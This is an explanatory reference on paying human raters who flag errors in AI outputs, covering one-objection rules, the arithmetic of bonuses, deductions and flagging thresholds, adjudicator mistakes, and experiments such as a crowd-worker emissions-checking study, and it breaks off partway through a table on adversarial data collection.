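# Bonuses, penalties and quotas for human raters who flag errors in AI outputs

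## What raters gain and lose by flagging an error

Companies that build AI systems pay raters, also called annotators, to judge whether the systems' answers are correct or acceptable. Developers use the raters' labels to train models, compare them and find where they fail. A single rater can easily miss a mistake, so developers often show the same answer to several raters and combine their verdicts, most simply by majority vote.

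In some schemes, an answer fails if one rater's objection is upheld, however many other raters approved it. The rater flags a specific error and attaches a demonstration, such as a corrected figure, a counterexample, a source that contradicts the answer or a test that the program fails. An adjudicator, who may be a senior rater, a panel or an automatic procedure, examines the demonstration and upholds the flag if the demonstration is sound.

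Under this rule, much depends on whether the one rater who noticed a problem objects, and therefore on how raters are paid. A rater on a flat fee per answer earns as much for passing an answer at a glance as for checking it, and earns nothing extra for writing up a demonstration of an error. A bonus for each upheld flag rewards that work, but it may also encourage raters to flag answers they haven't checked. Organisers can respond by deducting pay for each rejected flag, withdrawing the right to flag, or setting a quota on flags. Calculations below without a cited source are this reference's own and use illustrative dollar amounts and percentages.

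### The one-objection rule in numbers

Even experts miss many errors in AI answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains AI answers to difficult questions in several fields, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. On medical questions chosen to be hard for AI, a single clinician named the specific error in 34% of 160 flawed answers. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

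Suppose five raters independently check an answer with a subtle error, and each has a 20% chance of catching it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one catches it 67% of the time. A majority vote flags the answer only if at least three raters catch the error, which happens 6% of the time. Adding raters does not fix this when most of them miss most errors, because most votes will still be to approve.

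The one-objection rule also causes raters to fail more sound answers. If each rater gets a false flag past the adjudicator on 2% of sound answers, the five together wrongly fail about 10% of them, compared with less than 0.01% under majority voting. The harm depends on how many of the answers are sound. Among 1,000 answers of which 100 are flawed, the five raters catch about 67 flawed ones and wrongly fail about 86 sound ones. Doubling the panel to ten raters raises the share of flawed answers caught to 89% and the share of sound answers wrongly failed to 18%.

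Most direct tests of the rule come from AI verifiers checking mathematical proofs, where no one earns or loses money. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a language model over the same proof several times. Taking the majority verdict barely improved on a single reading, but rejecting a proof if any reading found a flaw brought steady gains. The most effective version read the whole proof, then re-read it in smaller and smaller pieces. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the verifier, this version caught 82% of flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for a single reading (calculated here from the paper's combined score). The share of sound proofs that passed fell from 92% to 85%.

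*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies the same rule and points out that further runs can only add flags, so missed errors fall and false rejections rise with each one. Organisers can also choose an intermediate rule. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a veto by a small minority of AI judges caught 30.9% of invalid outputs, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority, and still passed 95.5% of valid ones. The veto still missed more than two thirds of the invalid outputs, and no voting rule can catch an error that no judge noticed.

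The 67% figure also depends heavily on raters catching errors independently. Cymek (2024) does the same arithmetic for safety inspections in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. If one checker finds 70% of targets, two find 91% between them and three find 97.3%, but she cautions that real checkers are rarely independent. If five raters all notice the same fifth of errors, the panel catches only 20%, so the realistic figure for the example lies between 20% and 67%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a majority vote of nine AI judges was 72% accurate, where independence would predict about 94%, and finds that the difficulty of the items explains little of the gap.

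Pooling checkers' flags still helps if the checkers notice somewhat different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up if a single objection were enough to flag an output.

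People, unlike AI reviewers, may also change how hard they look when they know someone else is checking. Cymek had participants search images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs, with one person inspecting after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, Cymek found no sign of reduced effort, and people in pairs searched longer, found more targets and raised more false alarms than people working alone. When the second inspector could see the marks, they searched for less time than the first, raised fewer false alarms and found about as many targets. This is a modest argument for hiding raters' flags from one another until everyone on a panel has finished.

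### Searching and reporting

A rater makes two decisions before flagging an error. The first is whether to search for errors by opening the source, redoing the sum or running the code, or to approve the answer after a quick reading. If the search raises a suspicion, the rater then decides whether to report it, which means writing a demonstration and risking rejection. Silent approval can result from either decision, and the label is the same whether the rater never looked or had doubts and didn't report them.

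Evidence suggests that raters miss some errors they would recognise if someone pointed them out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters at OpenAI to find flaws in summaries of short texts. The raters found about 50% more flaws when they were shown AI-written criticisms, and most of the extra ones came directly from those criticisms.

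To report an error, a rater has to say exactly what is wrong, and people are noticeably worse at this than at sensing that something is wrong. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, expert programmers judged arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. They scored 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they only had to say whether the argument was right. When they had to explain the fault in a bad argument, their explanation matched the reference in 60% of cases, and in only 26% when the argument reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap may come from two people describing the same fault differently, but a rater who has to demonstrate an error faces that difficulty too.

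In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured raters' suspicion of errors separately from what they did about it. Twelve people with teaching experience saw an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had secretly altered some of the scores by two points or more on a five-point scale. The raters first recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could then revise their own. Their stated agreement separated altered scores from good ones reasonably well. Given one of each, they agreed less with the altered score about 77% of the time. Under a scheme that pays for flags, however, a rater who somewhat disagrees with a score but doesn't flag it earns no bonus.

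### The flagging threshold

The decision to report is easy to put into a formula. Let *b* be the bonus for an upheld flag, *d* the deduction for a rejected one, *c* the cost to the rater of preparing the demonstration (mostly time), and *m* the chance that the adjudicator upholds the flag. The rater spends *c* either way, gains *b* with probability *m* and loses *d* with probability 1 − *m*. Flagging pays on average when

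*mb* − (1 − *m*)*d* − *c* > 0,

which rearranges to

*m* > (*c* + *d*) / (*b* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the flagging threshold, the lowest chance of success at which flagging is worthwhile. If the bonus is $4 and a demonstration takes 50 cents' worth of the rater's time, the threshold is 12.5% with no deduction, 30% with a $1 deduction and 56% with a $4 deduction.

| Deduction | Flagging threshold | Expected gain at a 90% chance of success | At 50% | At 20% |
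|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12.5% | $3.10 | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| $1 | 30% | $3.00 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| $4 | 56% | $2.70 | −$0.50 | −$2.90 |

A $1 deduction for a wrong flag takes an average of 10 cents from a rater who is 90% likely to be right, and turns an expected gain into a loss for one who is 20% likely to be right. A $4 deduction also deters a rater who has a 50% chance of being right. Whether that is too strict depends on how much the organiser loses from a missed error, compared with the adjudicator's time. When a missed error does serious harm, the organiser would want raters to flag suspected errors even if they are well under 50% sure.

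Economists who study lawsuits have derived the same expression. In *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993) asked when an injured person will sue if winners receive an award and losers pay a penalty. Their "critical probability of prevailing" is the penalty plus the plaintiff's trial cost, divided by the award plus the penalty. They showed that raising the award and the penalty together can discourage weak claims without reducing the pressure on wrongdoers.

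In their example, one potential plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning, another has an 80% chance, and a trial costs each side $20,000. With an award of $100,000 and no penalty for losing, both sue. If the award rises to $174,000 and the penalty is $46,000, the weaker plaintiff no longer gains by suing, but the stronger one still does. The defendant's expected cost stays the same, and total spending on trials halves.

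Anyone who pays raters can likewise raise the bonus and the deduction together without changing the threshold. A bonus of $4 with a deduction of $1 gives a threshold of 30%, and so does a bonus of $11 with a deduction of $4. A flag with a 90% chance of success is worth $9 to the rater under the larger pair and $3 under the smaller. The derivation assumes that raters know their own chances and do not mind risk. A rater who feels 40% sure but is right 20% of the time will keep flagging under the smaller pair and lose 50 cents on average each time. A cautious rater may skip flags that are worthwhile under the formula, particularly if the deduction comes out of money already earned.

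The reward for a good flag also has to pay for the time spent searching. Once a rater suspects an error, that time is already spent and doesn't affect the decision to report. Before searching, however, the rater has to weigh the time against the chance of finding anything. With the $4 bonus and the $1 deduction, a 90% suspicion is worth $3. If only one answer in twenty yields such a suspicion, searching an answer is worth 15 cents on average, enough to cover 36 seconds of work for someone who values their time at $15 an hour. Rarer errors call for an even larger bonus or some other way of rewarding the search.

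*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out a search threshold of this kind and tests it on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5-5, which checked AI drafts against companies' financial statements. The instructions counted each lookup of a line as 3 minutes and each error that escaped as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer did check more when told of a higher error rate, though not in the pattern that the theory predicts. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, so one lookup is worthwhile from an error rate of about 1.6%. Partial checking can therefore make sense at error rates too low to justify a full check. But the reviewer was instructed to treat the 10 hours as its own loss. A paid rater does not bear the loss from an escaped error, and will search as if it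 were small unless the bonus makes up the difference.

### The adjudicator's mistakes

So far *m* has stood for the rater's chance of success, which is not the same as the chance of being right. Let *p* be the probability that the error is real, *u* the probability that the adjudicator upholds a flag on a real error, and *w* the probability that the adjudicator upholds a flag on a false one. Then

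*m* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

With a perfect adjudicator, *u* is 1, *w* is 0, and *m* equals *p*. A fallible one lowers *u* and raises *w*, which brings the good and bad flaggers' chances of success closer together. Suppose the threshold is 30%, as with the $1 deduction. If the adjudicator upholds 35% of false flags, a rater who knows that the answer is sound can still profit by flagging it. Now suppose the threshold is 56% and the adjudicator recognises only half of the real errors. A rater who is certain of an error then has a 50% chance of success and does better not to flag it. For the payments to work as intended, the threshold has to lie above *w* and below *u*, and no choice of bonus and deduction can achieve that if the adjudicator upholds false flags as often as true ones.

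Rasmusen (1995) similarly concluded that some plaintiffs bring meritless suits when they expect the court to err, whether or not its errors are predictable.

Human adjudicators sometimes uphold false flags. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) studied a two-stage, professional-style evaluation of machine translation in which raters reviewed error marks already on the text. The researchers added artificial marks where there was no error. On average the reviewers removed most of these, but a minority frequently let them stand. An average value of *w* can therefore hide a few very lenient adjudicators, and a rater who raises many baseless flags will eventually have one reviewed by a lenient adjudicator.

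When an adjudicator wrongly rejects a correct flag, the mistake is perhaps harder to notice than when they accept a wrong one, because their ruling usually becomes the official truth. Huang and colleagues re-examined proofs that a benchmark's graders had marked as sound but AI verifiers had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5-mini, they judged that 10 identified critical errors the graders had missed, 6 identified minor slips and 4 identified no real error. An adjudicator who followed the official grades would have rejected all 20 flags, and a deduction scheme would have penalized the verifier even for the 10 that identified critical errors. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were unfounded. A run of rejected flags therefore doesn't show whether a checker is guessing or is better than the adjudicator.

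### What a demonstration adds

Requiring raters to demonstrate an error is supposed to keep *w* low and *u* high by giving the adjudicator something definite to examine. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of AI agents for mathematical research, has its reviewers tie each defect to a particular section or claim, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, however many general endorsements it has. Saunders and colleagues had one person or model state a flaw and used a separate judgement to settle whether the criticism was valid. They reasoned that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. When that holds, an adjudicator can rule reliably on errors they would not have found themselves.

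Demonstrating an error also takes effort, but this discourages baseless flags more than valid ones only if a false error is harder to demonstrate than a real one, either because a convincing fake takes more work or because the adjudicator usually detects it. If both take the same work and are accepted equally often, the requirement discourages valid and baseless flags equally.

Suppose an adjudicator upholds one false flag in ten, the bonus is $4 and there is no deduction for rejected flags. A fake demonstration earns 40 cents on average, so a rater who spends 50 cents' worth of effort on it loses money. If a language model can write a plausible one for 10 cents, the rater makes 30 cents, and the organiser needs a deduction of about 33 cents to remove the profit. Proving a real error may take a lot of work. If it costs $3, the rater needs a 75% chance of being upheld to break even, even without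 a deduction, and many justified suspicions will fall short of that.

How hard it is to prove a real error or fake one depends on the kind of error. A wrong sum or a failing test is easy to prove and hard to fake. With a missing caveat, the rater has no sentence to point to and must argue that something should be there. The seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. That result is about finding errors rather than proving them, but if omissions are also harder to prove, a scheme that pays only for proven errors will push raters further towards the kinds that are easy to prove.

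### Frivolous flags and honest mistakes

A flag is frivolous if the rater raises it without believing the error is real or without checking. Lawyers define frivolous lawsuits in much the same way. In *Modeling Frivolous Suits*, Bone observes that most economic models deal with plaintiffs who know their case is worthless, but that much of what people call frivolous litigation comes from plaintiffs who sue without investigating. In his model, some plaintiffs skip the investigation even when they have ample time for it, the cost is moderate, and they know that a baseless suit will lose at trial and never draw a settlement offer.

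The model does not fully apply to raters, because they have no settlement to hope for. But they may still flag errors without checking. If objections to a certain type of claim are justified 15% of the time and the threshold is 12.5%, a rater can earn money by objecting to every such claim without checking any of them. With a threshold of 30%, the same habit loses money, so the rater has to investigate which flags are worth raising.

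A rater makes an honest mistake when they check an answer and believe it contains an error, but are wrong or fail to persuade the adjudicator. The people who run a payment scheme can't observe belief or effort, only that the flag was rejected. A deduction therefore falls on honest mistakes as well as other rejected flags, and it weighs most on raters who work on difficult answers, where careful people are often wrong. Suppose half of a conscientious rater's flags succeed, each successful flag earns a $4 bonus, and each flag takes effort worth 50 cents. Over 100 flags, that rater earns $100 net if the deduction for a rejected flag is $1, but loses $50 if it is $4. The $4 deduction would lead this rater to stop flagging, so the organiser would avoid 50 false alarms but miss 50 real errors.

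An organiser can learn more from a record of many flags than from any single ruling. One rejection could have almost any cause, while 18 rejections out of 20 suggest that the rater is careless or seriously disagrees with the adjudicator. Bone thinks that penalties are less promising than their popularity suggests and that early screening by judges deserves more attention. The equivalent for raters would be a quick look at each demonstration before anyone spends much time on it.

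### How each payment term moves the threshold

A larger bonus lowers the threshold and makes searching more worthwhile, but it encourages false flags as well as true ones. A deduction raises the threshold and takes the most from raters whose flags are most likely to be rejected. The threat of losing standing works like a deduction equal to the expected loss of future income. If each rejection adds five percentage points to the risk of losing $50 in later bonuses, the threat is equivalent to a $2.50 deduction and raises the threshold from 12.5% to 46%. Under a quota, raising one flag can use up the chance to raise another. If that other flag would have been worth $1.50, a cap on all flags adds $1.50 to *c* and puts the threshold at 50%, while a cap on rejected flags alone adds it to *d* and puts the threshold at 36%.

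## An experiment in which flagging an AI error required a correction

Demonstrating an error takes a rater time, and extra work makes raters less willing to flag, whether or not the error is real. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to that work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 crowd workers. The participants checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to type in the correct one.

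### How the experiment worked

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Every table came with a value for a particular year and "scope", which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 the emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along its value chain. Participants read that the values came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control where the errors appeared. They based the errors on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Some values came from the wrong year or scope, some contained a wrong digit, and some broke the definition rules shown on screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Experts had already established the right answers, so the researchers could score every judgment.

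The researchers varied three things independently, which produced eight groups. Half of the participants had to enter a corrected value whenever they marked one as wrong. The first three values were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Just before starting, half read that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The scores count only the last seven tables, in which everyone saw the same four wrong values and three right ones.

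### Fewer true flags and fewer false ones

Participants who had to supply a corrected value raised fewer flags than those who only had to click. They missed more errors but also flagged fewer correct values, and slightly more of their verdicts were right (68%, compared with 66%; p = 0.028). When the researchers controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but participants who had to supply a correction still raised fewer flags overall and fewer false flags.

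Beck and colleagues emphasise the harm in their abstract, writing that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. They do the same in the abstract of the journal version, *Bias in the Loop* (2026), and don't mention the fall in false flags in either. Their figures show that one kind of mistake increased while the other decreased, and an organiser needs to know how much each changed.

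Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), includes the full regression table from an earlier version of the analysis. The coefficients convert into rates for the model's baseline participant, an Asian woman aged 18 to 34 who was relatively sceptical of AI, worked quickly and saw three correct values first. Other participants start from different rates, but the model assumes that the correction requirement changes their odds by the same factor.

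| | Click only | Corrected value required |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus: sound values wrongly flagged | 37% | 32% |
| No bonus: wrong values approved | 32% | 34% |
| Bonus offered: sound values wrongly flagged | 40% | 29% |
| Bonus offered: wrong values approved | 29% | 37% |

Without a bonus, requiring a correction with each flag lowered the rate of false flags by about five percentage points and raised the rate of missed errors by about two. The fall in false flags is statistically clear, but the rise in missed errors is much less certain. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of nearly seven points.

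Taken at face value, the estimates imply that participants who had to type a correction raised on average about a quarter of a flag less over the seven tables. Nearly two thirds of the flags that disappeared were false, compared with about 29% of the flags people raised when they only had to click. Having to type a number therefore seems to have discouraged false flags more than correct ones. Organisers who require demonstrations hope for this effect, and it occurred here even though nobody checked the corrected values before counting the flags.

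Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. In a batch of 1,000 values of which 100 are wrong, the no-bonus rates imply about 2 more missed errors and about 49 fewer false flags. That is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than about 20 times as much damage as a false flag. In the experiment, where four values in seven were wrong, the break-even ratio is only about 1.7. People who know that errors are rare would probably flag less to begin with, so the first calculation is a rough guide at best.

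The benefit may also have depended on one difficult table. The value beside BlackBerry's table was correct, but recognising this required knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, and only 21% of participants got it right. The published averages imply that participants wrongly flagged this value about eight times in ten and the other correct values about one time in ten. This one table therefore accounted for a large share of the false flags that the requirement could have prevented. Beck and colleagues do not report the requirement's effect for each table, so the benefit might be considerably smaller on a set without such a difficult item.

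Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything the researchers varied. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, without being told of any link to the task. In Beck's table, a favourable attitude is associated with 38% higher odds of missing an error, while the correction requirement alone raises those odds by about 11%. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false flags. The first three values made no meaningful difference, so a run of early errors did not make participants more vigilant.

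### The same habit in surveys

Survey researchers have long known that people avoid answers that create more work. Many questionnaires use filter questions, in which one answer leads to follow-ups and the other does not. Someone who says they bought clothes last month, for example, may then have to describe each purchase. After a few such questions, some respondents start saying no to avoid the follow-ups. Beck and colleagues predicted for this reason that raters would flag fewer errors when flagging required a correction. They describe their result as a replication, citing Kreuter and co-authors (2011), Tourangeau and co-authors (2012) and Eckman and co-authors (2014).

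The comparison helps explain why the extra work does less damage in a rating task. Survey respondents usually know whether they bought clothes, so each time they avoid saying "yes", a fact is lost. Raters are often unsure whether a value is wrong, and if typing a correction seems hardly worth the trouble, they are likely to drop their weakest suspicions first. Some of those suspicions are correct, and under the one-objection rule an organiser may miss an error altogether if the only rater who suspected it doesn't flag it.

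Survey designers can ask all the filter questions before any of the follow-ups, so that respondents do not yet know that a "yes" leads to more questions. Respondents tend to say yes more often in this format. A rating scheme could similarly collect verdicts on a whole batch before asking for demonstrations. This would probably work best with new raters, because anyone who had completed a few batches would expect to be asked for them.

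Beck and colleagues suggest a more lasting separation, in which some people judge the values and others correct the rejected ones. The first group then has no reason to avoid flagging, but it also has less reason to hold back a weak flag. The organiser has to pay the second group to investigate flags that might not have been raised if flagging took a little effort. The person writing the demonstration also may not see what the flagger saw, unless the flagger at least points to the part of the answer that looks wrong.

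### Errors that effort could not catch

Participants caught 82% of wrong-digit errors and about 77% of errors where the value came from the wrong year or scope. They could find both kinds by comparing the value with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the definition rules to see.

When a scheme requires a corrected value, the type of error affects both whether raters notice it and whether they can correct it. Someone who spots a figure from the wrong year is already looking at the right one and can copy it, but someone who suspects that a figure breaks a rule may not know the correct one. If the form accepts only a replacement value, that person has to guess or approve the answer, even though a sentence naming the broken rule might have been enough for an adjudicator.

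The low catch rate also suggests that some participants lacked the knowledge to do better. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy across all participants, but in Beck's regression the fastest quarter did worse than everyone else. The baseline participant, who belongs to that quarter, approves about 32% of wrong values, compared with about 20% for similar people in the slower three quarters. Beyond the second-fastest quarter, extra time brought almost no improvement. People who choose to work slowly may differ in other ways, but these results fit a task in which a minimum of care matters and knowledge limits performance after that.

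### Why the bonus had no clear effect

Beck and colleagues offer a limit of this kind as one explanation for why the bonus failed. Participants who could win it flagged slightly more but were no more accurate. The researchers thought most participants were already trying hard, and some had written to say they enjoyed the work.

They also suggest that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. A participant with an average chance of finishing in the top tenth could expect 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the basic pay. People earned £1.95 for the ten tables, which took roughly nine minutes. At that rate, 7.5 pence pays for about 20 seconds of extra work, or two seconds per table. The offer was worth even less to people who doubted that they could reach the top tenth.

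The bonus also rewarded overall accuracy, so a correct approval counted as much as a correct flag, and a false flag lowered the score as much as a missed error. A participant who wanted to maximise their score, and didn't mind typing corrections, would therefore flag a value if they thought it was more than about 50% likely to be wrong. A bonus for each upheld flag could make it worth flagging values that were much less likely to be wrong, so the null result here is weak evidence of how raters would respond to such a bonus.

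In Beck's earlier analysis, the bonus and the correction requirement appeared to interact (lower half of the table above). Participants facing both raised fewer flags, including fewer false ones, than the separate effects would predict. They may also have missed more errors, though that estimate fell short of the usual standard of significance. The pattern may well be noise, because the extra fall in flags almost vanished among participants whose first three values were wrong, and Beck and colleagues later reported that including the interactions did not meaningfully change their results. It is therefore weak evidence that a reward for accuracy makes people reluctant to flag a value they cannot replace.

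### Performance pay for crowd workers

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offer a plausible explanation for the mixed results of earlier experiments with performance pay. They recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. For each mistake, the worker had to give the line number, the misspelt word and the correct spelling, which amounts to a flag with a short demonstration. They offered everyone $0.50, and offered some workers another $1 for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who weren't.

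Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes. Ho and colleagues think that many workers treat even a fixed payment as conditional, because the person who posted the task can reject poor work and refuse to pay. To test this, they told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers who got no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

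This helps explain why participants in the emissions experiment who had no bonus and had to type corrections still flagged most of the wrong values. Taken literally, the threshold formula predicts that they would never flag anything, since flagging took effort and earned them nothing. Fear of rejection, pride in the work or honesty may have played a part. Raters on a flat fee still have some incentive to flag errors, and paying per flag adds to it.

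Ho and colleagues found that a bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice it, while the exact standard for earning it matters less. This explains why Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), who compared fourteen ways of motivating crowd workers, found little difference in the quality of the work. Their bonuses added only 3 cents to a base payment of 30 cents. Two schemes did stand out, according to the researchers' summary, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One penalised workers who disagreed with others, and the other, "Bayesian Truth Serum", asked workers to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. Workers under each scheme averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08.

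Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that larger bonuses did not lead to better work than smaller ones. But as Ho and colleagues point out, the bonuses ranged from 4 to 32 cents on a basic payment of 1 cent, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' full effort. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it could not test whether the smallest one helped. When workers did two similar tasks in a row, changing the bonus between them did affect quality, which suggests that people judge an offer partly by comparing it with the previous one.

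Size is only part of the explanation. Ho and colleagues ran four different tasks, and the bonus improved quality only where workers who spent longer did better work. Extra time helps with proofreading because another pass usually turns up another mistake. It probably doesn't help with checking an emissions figure against an unfamiliar accounting rule, at least for someone who has already read the rule and misunderstood it. An organiser can cheaply test whether extra time helps by running a pilot and comparing the time raters spend with the errors they catch.

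A newer experiment, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), suggests that it also matters which cases carry the bonus. People working with an AI could earn either the same bonus on every case or one targeted at the cases where human judgement adds most. On cases where people generally outperform the AI, the uniform bonus lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 48.2%, while the targeted bonus raised it to 57.3%. Rewarding effort equally on every case can apparently draw people's attention away from the cases that need it.

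### A light demonstration and no deduction

Typing a number is about the easiest way a rater could demonstrate an error. In many of the tables, the correct figure was only a cell or two away. Finding a source that contradicts a medical claim, or writing a test that makes a program fail, might take ten minutes or an hour. If a few seconds of typing noticeably reduced flagging, requiring that much unpaid work could deter raters from making many justified flags. The experiment compared only two levels of effort, so it cannot show how quickly the loss grows as the required effort increases.

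The score also did not depend on whether the corrected value was right, so a participant who flagged a wrong value and typed a random number got full credit for the flag. If an adjudicator checked the corrections, raters would have a reason to find the right figure, and false flags would be harder to defend. Both effects could improve the trade-off, but adjudication might also discourage raters who are sure a value is wrong but unsure what should replace it.

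No participant lost money for a false flag, so the experiment does not show how the cost of a demonstration combines with a deduction. Both would raise the threshold for flagging. With a $4 bonus and a $1 deduction, for example, increasing the cost of a demonstration from 50 cents to $2 raises the threshold from 30% to 60%. An organiser who already requires a costly demonstration may therefore need little or no deduction.

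Ten tables are also too few to show what happens over a working day. Beck and colleagues expect people to find typing corrections more burdensome as they tire, and so to miss more errors later on. Professional raters do such work for weeks, so they also have far longer to learn which verdict takes the least time.

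## Bonuses for catching errors in labels and AI answers

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) paid reviewers $3 for each error they caught in another annotator's work, and took $3 from the annotator who had let it through. The emissions experiment did not pay anyone for individual flags.

### A $3 fine and a $3 bonus

Wen and colleagues built a test of whether AI can predict which of two research ideas will perform better in experiments. They had a language model extract the results for each pair of ideas from conference papers. The model made mistakes, so they hired 16 students of computer science or electronic engineering to compare each item with the original paper and rewrite or remove the faulty ones. The most common fault was recording a measure the wrong way round, for example treating a high score as good when a low one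 is better. In other items, the model made up figures or compared methods that the paper had not tested on equal terms.

Annotators earned $5 per annotation. In each of four rounds, the researchers drew 400 items at random and sent them to new annotators for review. If a reviewer found an error, the original annotator lost $3 and the reviewer earned an extra $3. Reviewers identified errors in 11% of the items in the first round and 2.5% in the last.

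That fall is too large to be due to chance, but the payments may not have caused it. No group of annotators worked without the fine and the bonus, and Wen and colleagues mention no change in the amounts between rounds. Each round also removed the errors reviewers had found, so the data were getting cleaner.

How much of the drop cleaning could explain depends on how items were sampled and how many errors reviewers caught. The finished test set has 1,585 items, so each round covered roughly a quarter of it. If each sample came from the whole set and reviewers caught every error they saw, cleaning alone would have cut the rate from 11% to about 4.6% by the fourth round. That would be about 18 errors, and reviewers found 10, a difference that could be due to chance. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, cleaning would have lowered the rate only to about 7.3%, so something else must have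 contributed. If each round sampled only items that no one had reviewed yet, earlier corrections could not have lowered the rate unless annotators also fixed the same mistakes elsewhere.

The reported error rate may have fallen because annotators became more careful after losing money, or because they learned the task. Reviewers may also have searched less thoroughly in later rounds, which would lower the rate because it counts only the errors they found. A rate of 2.5% could mean that 5% of items were wrong and reviewers missed half. The bonus also gave reviewers less reason to search as the data improved. A reviewer who caught every error would have earned an average bonus of 33 cents per item in the first round and 7.5 cents in the last. At $15 an hour, 7.5 cents pays for 18 seconds, which is hardly enough time to open a paper and find the right table.

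### Fining the annotator or the objector

The $3 fine was charged to the person who had passed a wrong item, whereas the deduction in the flagging threshold is charged to a person who raises an objection and fails to prove it. Fining the original annotator encourages careful work the first time, but it doesn't make a reviewer more cautious about objecting. If writing up an error takes 50 cents' worth of effort, a $3 bonus with no deduction for failure gives the reviewer a threshold of 17%. Charging $3 for a failed objection would raise it to 58%.

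The fine's direct effect on the first annotator was probably modest. If each round drew its sample from the whole set and reviewers caught half of the errors they saw, an error had about a 42% chance of being caught over the four rounds and cost the annotator $1.25 on average. Taking enough extra care to lower the chance of an error by ten percentage points was then worth about 12 cents, or half a minute's pay at $15 an hour. Annotators may also dislike being caught for reasons other than money.

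Setting the fine equal to the bonus also discourages annotators from planting mistakes. If the organiser only paid bonuses, one annotator could make a mistake on purpose, tell a friend where to find it and share the $3. An equal fine cancels that gain. But the pair would lose nothing by keeping quiet about each other's real mistakes, so it still makes sense to assign reviewers at random.

Wen and colleagues describe no deduction for wrongly reporting an error, and no adjudicator to decide whether a reported error was real. A dishonest reviewer could have collected $3 for each error they invented. The main safeguard was that anyone could check the figures against the source paper, and an annotator who had just lost $3 had a reason to do so.

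Few reviewers seem to have abused this. They reported errors in only 2.5% of the items in the last round, so the share with false reports can't have been higher than that. But these reviewers were students whom the researchers had screened and trained on 50 practice items, and anonymous raters with less to lose might behave differently. Checking the source also doesn't settle every case. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper that proposes an attack on AI systems and bad in one that proposes a defence, so a reviewer has to understand the paper as well as copy from it. An AI answer often has no single source document, and then a scheme without a deduction needs an adjudicator.

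### Paying people to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, a person tries to write an input that an AI model will answer wrongly, then sees the model's answer. If it differs from the answer the writer intended, the writer has in effect flagged an error, and the example demonstrates it. Researchers who collect difficult test questions this way often have other people judge whether the model was wrong.

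In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers a short passage and asked for a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. One passage described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model classed this as neither correct nor incorrect, but two other people agreed with the writer that it was correct.

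Everyone earned a standard rate, which rose as the rounds became harder. Writers earned a bonus only if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the writer's label, though Nie and colleagues don't give the amounts. Two verifiers checked each example that the model had apparently got wrong, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. Verifiers confirmed about half of the apparent errors.

| Round | Examples on which the model disagreed with the writer | Examples confirmed as model errors | Share of apparent errors confirmed |
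|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
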